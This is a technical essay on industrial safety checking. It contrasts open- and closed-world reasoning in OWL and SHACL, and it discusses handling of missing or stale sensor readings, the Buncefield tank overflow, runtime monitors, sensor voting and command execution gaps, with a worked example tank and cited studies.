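Many plants require every pressure vessel to have a relief valve, which opens before the pressure can burst the vessel. Suppose the model lists a vessel, R7, but no relief valve for it, and an engineer enters the requirement as an OWL axiom, "every vessel has a relief valve". The reasoner treats the axiom as true and infers that R7 has a relief valve that the model doesn't list. It therefore reports no error, and it answers yes to a query about whether R7 has a relief valve.

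In SHACL, the engineer would set a minimum count of one relief valve per vessel. A SHACL validator counts the valves in the data, finds none for R7 and reports a violation. This is clearly the better result for a safety requirement. The OWL axiom is worse than having no rule, because without it the reasoner would at least have returned "unknown".

The violation means that the record lists no valve for R7, but the vessel may still have one. Someone has to inspect the vessel and then correct either it or the data.

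The two tools can also interfere with each other. Some rule engines add a nameless placeholder to the data for each thing they infer exists. If SHACL runs afterwards, it counts the placeholder as a valve and R7 passes. Engineers can prevent this by also validating the original data, or by requiring every relief valve to have a proper identifier.

### Two names for one gauge

The unique-name assumption can make a check pass when it should fail. Suppose a tank must have two level gauges, and the model lists "LT-101" from the PLC program and "level transmitter 4" from the maintenance database. These could be two gauges or two names for one. OWL assumes neither, so the reasoner cannot confirm that the tank has two gauges until someone states that the names denote different devices. A SHACL count treats the two names as two gauges, so the tank passes even if it has only one.

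If an axiom sets an upper limit of one gauge and the model lists two, a SHACL count reports the excess. An OWL reasoner instead infers that the two names denote the same gauge and merges everything the model contains about them. This can produce odd facts far from the original mistake, such as a gauge wired to two input cards.

For redundant equipment, the remedy is to tie each name to a physical device. The model can require a serial number for every gauge and reject any two names that share one. An engineer may then state that the gauges are distinct and give a reason that an assessor can check on site.

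### The case for an open world

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a household robotics paper, gives the strongest recent defence of open-world reasoning in safety checks. It calls the open-world assumption "non-negotiable" for a safety-critical system whose perception is incomplete. A closed-world checker treats an object as nonexistent if the camera misses it, and a liquid as harmless if nobody has recorded that it is flammable.

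They add that a closed world also blocks useful plans. A robot with no information about whether a stove works must assume that it does not and refuse to cook, whereas an open-world checker can ask the user. This is a fair complaint about convenience, but the closed-world error here is a refusal, as with the permission wording at the tank. Missing the flammable liquid is the serious error. Together, the two arguments support checking what would be allowed if an unknown fact were assumed false before choosing a closed world. They do not rule out a closed world everywhere.

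The Verifiable Iterative Refinement Framework (VIRF) uses an OWL reasoner to check a language model's plans for kitchen tasks. A checker applies each step of a plan to a copy of the facts, runs the reasoner, and looks for anything that now fits the definition of an unsafe state. If it finds something, it sends the language model a report with the step, rule and facts responsible, and the model revises its plan.

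In one of their examples, the robot puts a pot into a microwave, closes the door and switches the microwave on. Only the last step is hazardous. The pot's material is not listed in the facts, but the reasoner finds the hazard by applying a general axiom that pots are metal. Vessel R7 was credited with a relief valve through the same kind of inference, which fills in an unlisted property. This inference is useful for the pot because it adds a hazard, but harmful for R7 because it adds a protection. A sensible policy for a plant model is to let the reasoner infer hazards freely but accept protective equipment only if someone has listed it.

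Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 simulated kitchen tasks. For each version, the table gives the share of final plans with a hazardous action, the share of tasks completed, and the share of safe tasks wrongly refused.

| Version | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Planner with all the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
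| Planner with one report from the checker after a failure | 0.0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
| Checker that rejects without explaining | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF with rules from safety documents only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| VIRF with handwritten rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

The full system needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average. Compared with unexplained rejections, explained rejections recovered many tasks that the planner would otherwise have abandoned.

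However, the results do not support the claim about open worlds, because every version with a checker used the same kind of open-world reasoner. Those versions differed in their rules and feedback. With rules taken only from documents, the reasoner let through almost as many hazardous plans as the planner produced without a checker. The missing rules were mostly common sense, and no assumption about missing facts can make up for a missing rule. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave, which counts as unsafe only if some axiom covers it.

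Even if the 210 tasks had been a random sample of kitchen work, finding no hazardous plans among them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1.4%. They were not a random sample, and the team that wrote the rules also corrected the benchmark's safety labels. With a weaker language model as the planner, 1.3% of the full system's plans were hazardous. A checker that caught every hazard would give zero with any planner, so the zero is partly due to the stronger planner.

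The facts in these tests were also complete and correct, because a person had checked them by hand. That was reasonable for testing the reasoner, but the argument for an open world rests on incomplete perception, which these tests excluded. In a separate test on 30 scenes, the perception system had an F1 score of 76.3%, against 35.8% for a version built on a conventional object detector. F1 combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of real objects that the system reports. If the two shares were equal, the system would miss about one object in four. The score covers only the names of objects, while many of the rules depend on materials and states.

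### A closed step inside an open-world checker

VIRF's published checking procedure reports a plan as unsafe if a precondition fails or the reasoner derives a hazard, and as safe otherwise. The reasoner makes the open-world assumption, but the procedure then treats any unproven hazard as absent. This applies the closed-world assumption to hazards, where it is most harmful.

The general description of VIRF does include an "unknown" verdict that leads to a question for the user. Wu and colleagues implement this by having the perception system enter "unknown" as a value. One of their rules classifies a running microwave as unsafe if it contains an object whose material is "unknown". This is a good technique that could also work for the tank. A gauge that detects its own fault can send the value "invalid", which a rule can then refer to. But the technique covers only gaps that the system has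 detected. A gauge that has failed completely sends nothing, and an object that the camera missed has no entry to mark "unknown".

The team's test of faulty perception shows the same limit. VIRF produced no hazardous plan in any of the three scenarios, which involved a plate that was both plastic and metal, a spray bottle whose contents had the value "unknown", and a tomato to slice with no knife in the facts. But the plan needed the missing knife, so its absence could only stop the plan, and none of the scenarios removed a hazard from the facts. If the facts contained a bottle of ammonia and left out the bleach beside it, the reasoner would derive no danger, and the procedure would return "safe". Wu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the checker would miss the hazard if a chemical bottle were overlooked.

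They may also credit open-world reasoning with an advantage that comes from writing rules about general classes. They argue that an ontology can recognise dangers nobody foresaw, since a rule about conductive objects near live appliances also covers a screwdriver that no rule mentions. This is a real advantage over rules about individual objects, but a closed-world program can use general classes too.

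### Inferring in an open world and validating in a closed one

Factory software can use both assumptions. *KAPPS* (Hoffmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture for a factory that takes back used products and builds their parts into new ones. Its central record is a knowledge graph, a network of facts about products, machines and operations. OWL reasoning adds facts to the graph under the open-world assumption, such as which machines can do a job. SHACL validates each change under the closed-world assumption before it enters the graph, and rejects the whole change if it breaks a constraint.

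Hoffmann and colleagues justify the closed-world step on the grounds that a missing precondition should lead to rejection, whereas an open-world reasoner would leave the matter undecided. The argument fits state changes well, because an operation should not start merely because nobody has proved that it lacks a workpiece.

They tested the design on simulated conveyor modules, each of which can hold one box. Modules normally reserve a place on the next module before sending a box. In one test, a module skipped the reservation and sent a box to a module that already had one. SHACL validation rejected the change because it put two boxes on one module. In the other test, a service marked a box as delivered while a module still held it, and validation rejected that change too. If the one-box limit had existed only as an OWL axiom, the reasoner would have inferred that the two box names in the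 first test referred to the same box, unless the data stated that they were different.

Two planted faults are enough to show that the mechanism works, but they are little evidence of how complete the constraints are. For example, one published constraint is meant to ensure that exactly one module holds each box in transit by counting the box's holders. As printed, the query collects the recorded holders and groups them by box, so a box with no recorded holder forms no group and appears to pass. Neither planted fault would have revealed this. Closed-world validation detects missing records only if the person writing the query accounts for them.

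SHACL validation can prevent an unsafe action only if the equipment waits for the graph to accept the change before acting. If a module moves one box into another and reports the move afterwards, SHACL rejects the update, but the boxes have already collided and the graph still shows them apart.

For the same reason, a plant should validate measurements less strictly than commands. Suppose the tank's model accepts only levels up to 2.70 m, since higher levels break the safety constraint. If the gauge reads 2.74 m, the model rejects the reading and keeps the last acceptable one, so the operators get no warning that the level is unsafe. The plant should use constraints on what may happen to reject commands, but a measurement that breaks such a constraint should enter the model and raise an alarm.

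Hoffmann and colleagues do not claim that the sensor values in their graph are true, and they have not yet measured how fast the system handles changes under load. The architecture therefore looks suitable for approving operations in a factory, but no evidence yet supports using it within a one-second control cycle.

Closed-world checks are also useful in analyses that don't control equipment. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (Hacker, Sen and colleagues, 2024) models homes with solar panels, batteries and heat pumps to calculate how a cyberattack on these devices would affect the power grid. It uses closed-world checks because the calculation needs every input. For example, SHACL verifies that each generator has exactly one value for reactive power. The checks run on the imported grid data, then again on the model after a program has added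 the control equipment. Because the constraints are separate from the data, the same model can be checked for different amounts of detail in different studies.

If a generator has no value recorded, a check of this kind reports that the record is not good enough for the job. It does not conclude that the generator produces no reactive power. This is the safest use of closed-world reasoning, because it leaves the gap for a person to resolve and never infers a fact about the plant from it.

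### Closing part of the world

KAPPS divides the assumptions by task. Engineers can also divide them by subject, closing the world for some kinds of statement and leaving it open for the rest. This is local closed-world reasoning. Let C be the set of properties and relations for which someone has declared the model complete. The rule becomes:

if KB ⊬ A, and the property or relation in A belongs to C, assume not A.

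A statement about anything outside C stays unknown if it can be neither proved nor disproved. A declaration can be narrow. For example, the model might be complete about the valves that feed tank T1 but incomplete about those that feed T2.

One way to close a relation in OWL is to add an axiom such as "everything that feeds T1 is V1 or V2". With statements that the valves are distinct, the axiom lets the reasoner prove that valve V3 does not feed T1. If an electrician later records that V3 does feed it, the reasoner reports a contradiction. This is much more useful for a safety model than negation as failure, which would change the answer without revealing that the earlier declaration was wrong.

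Engineers can also mark some axioms as integrity constraints, which a program uses to check the data rather than to infer new facts. "Every vessel has a relief valve" then means that the data must name a relief valve for every vessel. The reasoner still applies the other axioms under the open-world assumption. If the data describe R7 only as an autoclave, the reasoner uses the axiom that every autoclave is a vessel to infer that R7 is one, and the constraint then requires a named relief valve for it. Open-world inference thus identifies the equipment that a requirement covers before the closed-world check looks for missing items. Running a SHACL check after the reasoner gives much the same result, provided that the check does not count placeholders as valves.

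The hard part is justifying the decision to declare a list complete. This is easier when the facts on the list exist only because someone recorded them. For example, an operator may override an interlock only if the plant manager has granted permission, so an operator who is not on the list of permissions has none. Such a list is complete by definition, and treating it as closed requires only proof that it is the official list.

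Most facts about a plant hold whether or not anyone records them. A pipe carries liquid even if it is missing from the drawing. To close a list of such facts, the owner has to show that the list is complete, and sampling is rarely enough. Suppose engineers pick 60 of a plant's 400 field devices at random and find all of them in the model. With 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the devices, or some 19, could still be missing, and one of them could be a bypass valve on the tank's inlet. A full survey of the pipes that enter the tank takes less work than a survey of the plant, and it justifies a narrower but useful closure.

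Surveys also go out of date, so the declaration should state a date and a boundary, and it should expire when anyone works on the equipment inside that boundary.

A survey does not help with facts that change from minute to minute, such as who is in a room. For these, the owner has to show that every change produces a record, that the record arrives within a known time, and that a lost record is noticeable. An entrance that two people can pass on one badge fails the first condition. Numbering the messages helps with the third, because a gap in the numbers reveals a lost message. A regular signal from the badge reader shows that an absence of records means nobody has entered. Hoffmann and colleagues plan a related measure for their factory, where a service removes its address from the graph when it shuts down properly but not when it crashes. They want a watchdog to delete the addresses of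 services that have gone silent. Neither the open-world nor the closed-world assumption detects outdated facts, which are as dangerous as missing ones.

Sometimes it is better to make the list unnecessary. If everyone who enters the tank first puts a personal padlock on the inlet valve's isolator, the valve cannot open while anyone is inside, so no program has to infer that the tank is empty.

For a plant like the one around the tank, these considerations lead to a different choice for each kind of information.

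| Information | Choice | Reason | Failure if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of equipment and connections | Open, except within a boundary that someone has fully surveyed and nobody has changed since | A device can exist without a record | If closed too early, an unlisted bypass fills the tank while the model shows every inlet valve shut. If never closed, no check can confirm that nothing else feeds the tank |
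| Permissions | Closed, except for commands that lead to the safe state | A permission exists only if someone has granted it | If open, a command that nobody considered has no clear verdict and may get through. If closed without the exception, a missing entry can stop the controller from shutting the inlet valve |
| Hazards | Open, so that "no hazard found" never counts as "safe" | Nobody can list every hazard, and sensors miss some | If closed, a chemical that the camera missed or nobody entered counts as harmless |
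| Sensor health | Closed for "healthy", so that a sensor counts as healthy only while it keeps confirming it; open for "faulty" | A dead sensor cannot report its own fault | If "faulty" is closed instead, a dead gauge counts as working, and the heater can run dry |
| People present | Open, unless every entrance records every person and a lost record is noticeable | People can enter without leaving a record | If closed without that evidence, the inlet valve opens on a worker. If open despite good evidence, the tank can never restart without a manual inspection |

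## Acting when the state of the system is unknown

A system's state is unknown when the available information does not settle whether a safety constraint holds. A checker can return "unknown" in that case, but the plant still does something, because a tank's inlet valve, for example, is always in some position. The right response depends on why the information is missing and how soon the process could reach a limit.

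### Five kinds of unknown state

| Kind | Example at the tank | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reading | The gauge's cable breaks | No message by the time one was due |
| Stale reading | The network keeps delivering the level from 40 s ago | The time stamp no longer advances |
| Contradictory readings | One gauge reads 1.80 m and a second reads 2.40 m | The difference is larger than the two errors allow |
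| Plausible but false reading | The gauge sticks at 1.80 m while the tank fills | None in the reading itself; other data may reveal it |
| Situation outside the model or the training data | A crew has fitted a larger pump | The plant departs from the model's predictions, or the inputs look unlike the training data |

A controller cannot at first tell a lost message from a late one. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for monitors that collect messages from several computers. Sequence numbers reveal a gap only once a later message arrives, so if the gauge stops sending permanently, the monitor needs an assumption about timing to detect the loss. With one reading a second and a network delay of at most 0.5 s, the tank's controller can declare a reading missing 1.5 s after the previous measurement. Without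 a limit on the delay, no wait would be long enough to rule out a late message.

In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) list four ways a record can be damaged on its way to the monitor: an item can get lost, change its value, swap places with its neighbour or appear twice. They then ask which properties are immune to which kind of damage. For the tank, an alarm on any reading above 2.70 m still works if readings arrive twice or in the wrong order, but one lost reading could hide a brief excess. A check on the rate of rise is more fragile. If the level rises 1 cm a second and one reading is lost, the readings on either side of the gap differ by 2 cm, so the check calculates twice the real speed unless it uses time stamps.

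### The Buncefield overflow

A plausible but false reading is the most dangerous of the five, and one played a central part in the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. The sequence of events comes from *Buncefield*, the account that the COMAH Competent Authority (the British regulators for major accident hazards) published after the criminal trial.

Petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on the evening before the explosion. At 03:05 the level on the control-room display stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. Three alarms, set at different levels, all used the same gauge, so none of them could sound, and the supervisors usually relied on the alarms. A separate high-level switch should then have shut the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it was not working. By 05:37 petrol was spilling out of vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres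 escaped before the vapour exploded just after 06:00. Over 40 people were injured, nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

The displayed level did not change for more than two and a half hours. At 550 m³ an hour, the lower of the two flow rates that the regulators give for that pipeline, about 1,400 m³ would have entered the tank, nearly a quarter of its capacity. Yet each reading was plausible and below every alarm level. A checker that checked only the level would have returned "permit" without reporting any uncertainty.

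Comparing the level reading with the inflow could have exposed the fault, but the supervisors had no independent measurement of the flow in that pipeline. A steady level was also possible without a fault, because a tank could supply road tankers while it filled from a pipeline. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when level and filling data disagreed.

The example tank has the same weakness. With the inlet fully open and the outlet shut, the level must rise by 10 cm in ten seconds. Gauge error can account for at most 4 cm of that, so an unchanged reading must be wrong. But nobody measures the tank's outflow, and with the outlet open, a steady level could mean that liquid is leaving as fast as it enters. A flow meter on the outlet would make the comparison possible.

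The gauge's history was also better evidence than its current reading. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. A plant should treat such a gauge as unreliable until someone finds the cause, even while it appears to work.

The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010) warns that without the lock such a switch can seem to work when tested and still not work in normal use. It would therefore also have been plausible, but wrong, to judge the switch healthy after a test.

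### Truth tables for three verdicts

Most commands have to satisfy several constraints, so a checker needs rules for combining verdicts when one of them is "unknown". The usual rules come from the logician Stephen Kleene, and they give the same result whichever of two verdicts comes first.

| Two verdicts | Both must permit ("and") | One permit is enough ("or") |
|---|---|---|
| permit, permit | permit | permit |
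| permit, unknown | unknown | permit |
| permit, deny | deny | permit |
| unknown, unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown, deny | deny | unknown |
| deny, deny | deny | deny |

"Not" swaps permit and deny and leaves unknown unchanged. Safety constraints normally combine with "and", so one denial is enough to deny the action, and the checker need not wait for the missing readings. Rules with alternatives use "or", as in "the valve may open if the high-level switch is healthy or an operator is watching the tank".

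The tables are conservative and sometimes return "unknown" when the known facts settle the answer. Suppose the heater may run above 0.50 m under recipe A and above 0.80 m under recipe B, the level is 1.80 m, and the signal that identifies the recipe is missing. "Recipe A and high enough" and "recipe B and high enough" are both unknown, so the table combines them into "unknown", even though the heater is allowed under either recipe. A checker can resolve this by trying each possible value of the missing fact and permitting the command if every trial permits it. The number of trials doubles with each additional missing yes-or-no fact.

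### Monitors that answer "inconclusive"

Runtime verification is the study of monitors, programs that observe a running system and compare it with a specification. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two reasons why a monitor may reach no conclusion: it observes only part of the system, and only the run so far.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) defines the three answers a monitor can give about an unfinished run. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. For example, if the tank's valve must shut within ten seconds of a single close command, the answer is "?" until the valve shuts or the time runs out. If the valve is still open after that, the answer is permanently "false".

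*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies the same scheme to radio procedures and reports a pending obligation as not yet violated, so that nobody gets an alarm before the response is due. This is sensible for alarms but would be a poor basis for permissions, since "not yet violated" is no reason to open a valve. The paper also notes that an authorisation missing from the record may never have been given, or may have been given before recording began. A monitor that restarts in the middle of a shift should therefore start with its facts unknown, because its record may have the same gap.

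Partial observation needs a different remedy. Ferrando and Malvone point out that standard monitors treat the absence of a proposition as its negation, which is the closed-world assumption again. In one of their examples, an inspection rover at a nuclear site must not abort its mission unless there is gamma radiation. In a sample run, the rover turns back and the record contains no entry for gamma radiation, so a standard monitor reports a violation. But the retreat could have been correct if the radiation sensor had failed. They propose storing two entries for each proposition, one for "confirmed true" and one for "confirmed false". When neither is present, the monitor treats the proposition as unknown.

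### Monitors that carry ranges

Recording the level only as "unknown" when the tank's gauge fails discards a lot of information. The level is still near its last value, and a monitor can track the range it must lie in. The heater rule, which has a threshold of 0.50 m, then gives "permit" for a range of 0.55 to 0.60 m, "deny" for 0.30 to 0.45 m, and "unknown" only for a range that includes the threshold.

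The same idea works for connections between devices. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) checks which software components of a robot are connected. Let *L* be the connections that must exist and Π those that may exist. At any time, the monitor has a set ℓ of connections that it has established and a larger set *u* of those that it has not ruled out. Then

PASS if *L* ⊆ ℓ and *u* ⊆ Π,
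FAIL if *L* ⊄ *u* or ℓ ⊄ Π,

and the verdict is UNKNOWN in all other cases. To pass, the monitor must have established every required connection and ruled out every forbidden one. If one query gets no reply, the connection stays in *u* without entering ℓ, because silence does not prove absence.

This scheme gives no verdict when the evidence is contradictory. Suppose one gauge on the tank reads 1.80 m, which puts the level between 1.78 and 1.82 m. If a second gauge reads 1.83 m, which puts the level between 1.81 and 1.85 m, the two readings together narrow it to between 1.81 and 1.82 m. If the second gauge instead reads 2.40 m, the ranges do not overlap, so no level fits both readings. As with a contradictory ontology, a program has to check for this first, or "every possible level is safe" will hold simply because no level is possible.

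According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data do not explicitly account for measurement uncertainty, so their verdicts can appear more certain than they are. Representing uncertain values as simple ranges tends to make verdicts less certain than they could be, because ranges don't record how quantities are related. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows this with a monitor that adds up a processor's last three load values and checks the sum against a limit of 15. The first value is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

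After the third value, the sum lies between 10 and 14. At the fourth, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the missing first value. A monitor that uses ranges subtracts a value between 1 and 5 from one between 17 and 21 and gets 12 to 20, so it cannot determine whether the sum exceeds the limit of 15. A monitor that writes the missing value as a symbol *x* computes (*x* + 9) + 7 − *x* = 16, which is a definite violation.

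The symbol helps at the tank if someone can show that the gauge's error is a constant offset. The offset cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from another, which removes the 4 cm of uncertainty about each change in level. Kallwies and colleagues also show that such a monitor can work with a fixed amount of memory if its rules use only logic or only linear arithmetic. If the rules mix the two, full precision can require memory that grows with the length of the run. A PLC's memory cannot grow this way, so its monitor would have to use wider ranges in some cases.

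### How long the last good reading lasts

Suppose the tank's gauge reads 2.00 m and then fails. With *t* as the age of that reading in seconds, the inlet valve may stay open while

2.00 + 0.02 + 0.01*t* + 0.01 + 0.05 ≤ 2.70.

The 2.00 is the last good reading, and 0.01*t* is the most that the level can have risen in the *t* seconds since. The other terms are the margins used to set the 2.62 m threshold: 0.02 for gauge error, 0.01 for one more control cycle and 0.05 for the rise while the valve closes. The fixed terms add up to 2.08 m, which leaves 0.62 m for the 0.01*t* term, so the valve may stay open for 62 s.

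For any last reading *r*, the time is (2.62 − *r*)/0.01 seconds, which is 162 s at 1.00 m and 12 s at 2.50 m. A fixed rule such as "close the valve after 30 s without a reading" would act earlier than necessary in the first case and too late in the second.

The age is counted from the moment of measurement, so a message that took 3 s to arrive starts with *t* = 3. If the gauge and the controller have separate clocks, the largest possible difference between them is also subtracted from the limit. If the clocks may differ by 2 s, the controller should close the valve once the measured age reaches 60 s.

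The heater has no such grace period because the tank's maximum outflow is still unmeasured. A controller that loses the gauge reading has to switch the heater off at once. If a measurement showed that the level can fall by at most 1 cm a second, the same kind of calculation would let the heater stay on for nearly two and a half minutes from a level of 2.00 m. The same gauge failure can therefore require different responses from two actuators on one tank.

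None of this helps if the gauge sticks. If it keeps sending 2.00 m every second, the reading is never more than one second old, so the calculation always allows the valve to stay open. At full inflow with the outlet shut, the liquid passes the limit after 70 s and the rim after 100 s.

### Choosing a response

Holding the last command is the least disruptive response and suits short gaps. It needs the time limit just calculated and a range for the process, because holding the valve still does not stop the level from rising.

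The controller can also ask a person to check the level. Someone at the tank can read a sight glass or dip the liquid, and HSE's alert lists close supervision and dipping among the temporary measures for tanks whose switches are in doubt. But if the walk to the tank takes three minutes and only 62 s remain to close the valve, the controller has to close it before the answer arrives. A question to an operator therefore needs a deadline and a safe default if nobody answers. Like any other reading, the operator's answer has an error and an age.

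A redundant sensor is usually the best remedy for a missing or stale reading, provided it does not share the fault. When readings contradict each other, the controller can use whichever value is worse for the command it is considering. With gauges at 1.80 m and 2.40 m, it would use 2.40 m for the valve and 1.80 m for the heater. This assumes at least one gauge is right.

Reducing output gives the controller more time. If the tank's controller starts to throttle the valve one second after the last good reading, the valve is half open five seconds later, and the level then rises at no more than 0.5 cm a second. Closing the valve from there takes five seconds and adds about 1 cm to the level. The permitted time from 2.00 m grows from 62 s to 129 s. The extra 67 s are available only if the valve has a position sensor, because without one the controller has to assume full inflow.

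Switching from the learned controller to a simple fallback controller makes sense when the learned controller is the problem, but it helps little with a failed gauge if the fallback reads the same gauge. The remaining response is to stop, which means bringing the plant to its safe state. Stopping the example tank loses some production and does little other harm, so it is a good default once the time has run out.

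### When stopping does harm

Stopping equipment can create a hazard when another process depends on it. Suppose the tank supplied cooling water to a reactor at 0.01 m³/s. At a level of 2.00 m it holds 4 m³, so after the inlet valve closes, the reactor has cooling for less than 400 s. Closing the valve is therefore safe only for a limited time, and the response needs a second step, such as starting another water supply or cooling the reactor down, which has to finish before the tank is empty. Engineers have to write that step down in advance because there won't be enough time to work it out calmly after the valve closes.

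Needless stops also make a plant less safe, though more slowly. At 86,400 checks a day, a detector that raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks stops the tank eight or nine times a day. If each restart takes 20 minutes, the plant loses almost three hours a day, and someone will soon find a way to switch the detector off. If the detector catches 99% of dangerous situations while it is on, but people bypass it half of the time, it catches only about half of them overall. A cruder detector that catches 90% and stays on all the time protects people much better.

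People can adapt even to alarms that are not false, as the eight supervisors at Buncefield did. Each used the three alarm levels differently, and when storage space was short, the fuel sometimes rose above even the highest one. The written procedures gave no guidance on when, if ever, this was acceptable.

One remedy is to act only after two suspicious checks in a row. At the tank, the extra second reduces the margin by 1 cm. Waiting for a second check removes isolated glitches but not disturbances that last several seconds, so the owner has to measure the improvement rather than square the error rate. A bypass should also expire by itself and leave a record, so that someone who can fix the detector notices frequent bypassing.

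### Voting among sensors

When redundant sensors vote on whether to stop the equipment, requiring more of them to agree makes needless stops less likely but missed hazards more likely. Suppose each high-level switch independently has a 1% chance of failing to signal when the level is high and a 1% chance of signalling when it is not.

| Arrangement | Misses a high level | Signals without cause |
|---|---|---|
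| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Two switches, either can close the valve | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two switches, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three switches, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement, two out of three, improves both figures, which is why it is popular where accidents and stops are both expensive. For gauges with a continuous reading, the equivalent is to take the middle value of three. If the gauges read 1.80, 1.81 and 2.40 m, the controller uses 1.81 m. A single wrong gauge cannot push the result outside the range of the two good readings.

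The figures in this table depend largely on the assumption that the switches fail independently. If one failure in twenty disables all the switches at once, through a shared power supply or the same mistake by the same technician, two-out-of-three voting misses a high level about 0.08% of the time instead of 0.03%. A fourth or fifth switch would hardly improve that figure, since most of the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

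Tank 912 had a gauge and a switch, either of which should have prevented the overflow. If two devices each fail on 1% of demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one demand in 10,000. But the gauge on Tank 912 stuck about once a week, and the switch could not work at all. The COMAH Competent Authority describes how each device made the staff depend more on the other. The result of a vote among redundant devices is only as trustworthy as the evidence that each device works, including evidence that it was returned to service after its last test.

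### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A learned controller can receive correct, fresh and consistent readings and still be in a situation its training did not prepare it for. An out-of-distribution detector compares the current inputs with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Fraunhofer IKS's *How constraint-aware models can make industrial operations safe and efficient* describes the German research institute's design, in which such an alarm activates a supervisor. The supervisor may be a set of rules, a conventional controller, a person or a safe stop. DeepMind's data-centre controller similarly discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence.

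Fraunhofer IKS gives no error rates for its detector, and an owner needs them to judge it. Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. That setting is useless for a control loop, because rejecting 5% of ordinary inputs would mean 4,320 false alarms a day at the tank. A plant needs a far lower false-alarm rate, but lowering it lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

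The false-alarm rate is easy to measure, since a detector that runs once a second gets 86,400 trials from each day of ordinary operation. The miss rate is much harder to measure. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of unfamiliar situations, a tester must present it with 299 of them and see it catch every one. Even then, the claim holds only for situations like those tested, and the ones that matter are those nobody thought of, so a published miss rate is best read as a result about the test set.

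Some dangerous situations produce familiar inputs. A gauge stuck at 1.80 m gives the tank's controller the most ordinary input it receives, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have raised an alarm at Buncefield unless it also checked how readings changed over time. A larger pump also leads to familiar inputs, because every level between empty and full occurs in the training data.

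Comparing the model's predictions with the plant's behaviour is more promising for the pump. If the new pump raises the level by 1.5 cm a second, that is 0.5 cm a second more than the model's maximum. Gauge error can explain 4 cm of excess, so the check detects the pump after a little more than 8 s. From that moment the stale-reading sum is also invalid, because the faster inflow cuts its limit for a starting level of 2.00 m from 62 s to 39 s.

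### Commands that become wrong on the way

The state can also change after the controller has checked it. D'Agati and colleagues call this the execution gap. In their October 2026 study, they ask where the last check must take place to catch a command that was right when the controller chose it but is wrong by the time it takes effect.

Their main test uses the conveyor restart. The planner submits a command that assumes the line is in its "run" state, and an operator pauses the line shortly afterward. The team ran such tests on six arrangements of computers: a single server, reserved processor cores on that server, separate software containers with an artificial network delay, two machines on a long-distance link, two on a local wireless network, and small embedded boards. A further test used OpenPLC, a software PLC. The controllers repeated their scan every 10 ms.

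The first defence was a program that checked each command against a central copy of the plant's state and blocked any command whose assumption the copy contradicted. But the PLC holds the actual line state and the copy lags behind it, so the PLC could register a pause before the copy did. A pause could also come between the check and the conveyor's start. On the container testbed, pauses that came 6 to 16 ms after a command was submitted went undetected at least half of the time. On the long-distance link, the vulnerable period extended to 200 ms, the longest delay tested. Recording the authorisation and checking the copy in one indivisible step did not help, because the command still had to travel afterwards.

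Only a check inside the PLC's own scan closed the gap, and the team tried two kinds. An interlock reads the line state just before the conveyor starts. The other kind uses a version number that goes up each time the line state changes. The command includes the number read during the earlier check, and the PLC rejects the command if its current number is different.

| Check in the PLC, after the check on the copy | Conveyor started on a paused line | Conveyor started after a pause that had already ended |
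|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The right-hand column covers an operator who pauses the line and resumes it before the command arrives. The interlock detects that the line is running and lets the command through. Whether it should is a policy decision. If the operator paused the line so someone could reach into the machine, a restart based on the earlier situation is a bad idea.

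D'Agati and colleagues interpret the zeros cautiously, because these results follow from the design and mainly confirm that the programs implement it. The figure of 567 depends on when the team injected the pauses, so it is not a general failure rate. The length of the unprotected interval is the result that carries over to other plants.

Version checks can also block valid commands. If one version number covers the whole plant, any sensor update changes it. With 100 unrelated updates a second, checking such a number blocked 64% of valid commands on the container testbed and 99% on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The expected share of valid commands blocked is roughly the update rate multiplied by the time between the two readings of the number. On the Raspberry Pi that time was 8.6 ms, which gives 86%, somewhat below the measured 99%.

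A number that covers only the variables in the command's conditions avoided these refusals, but it still blocked 37% of valid commands when one condition involved a pressure that changed constantly without crossing its threshold. A number that changes only when a condition switches between true and false blocked no valid commands, but it required more work from the central store.

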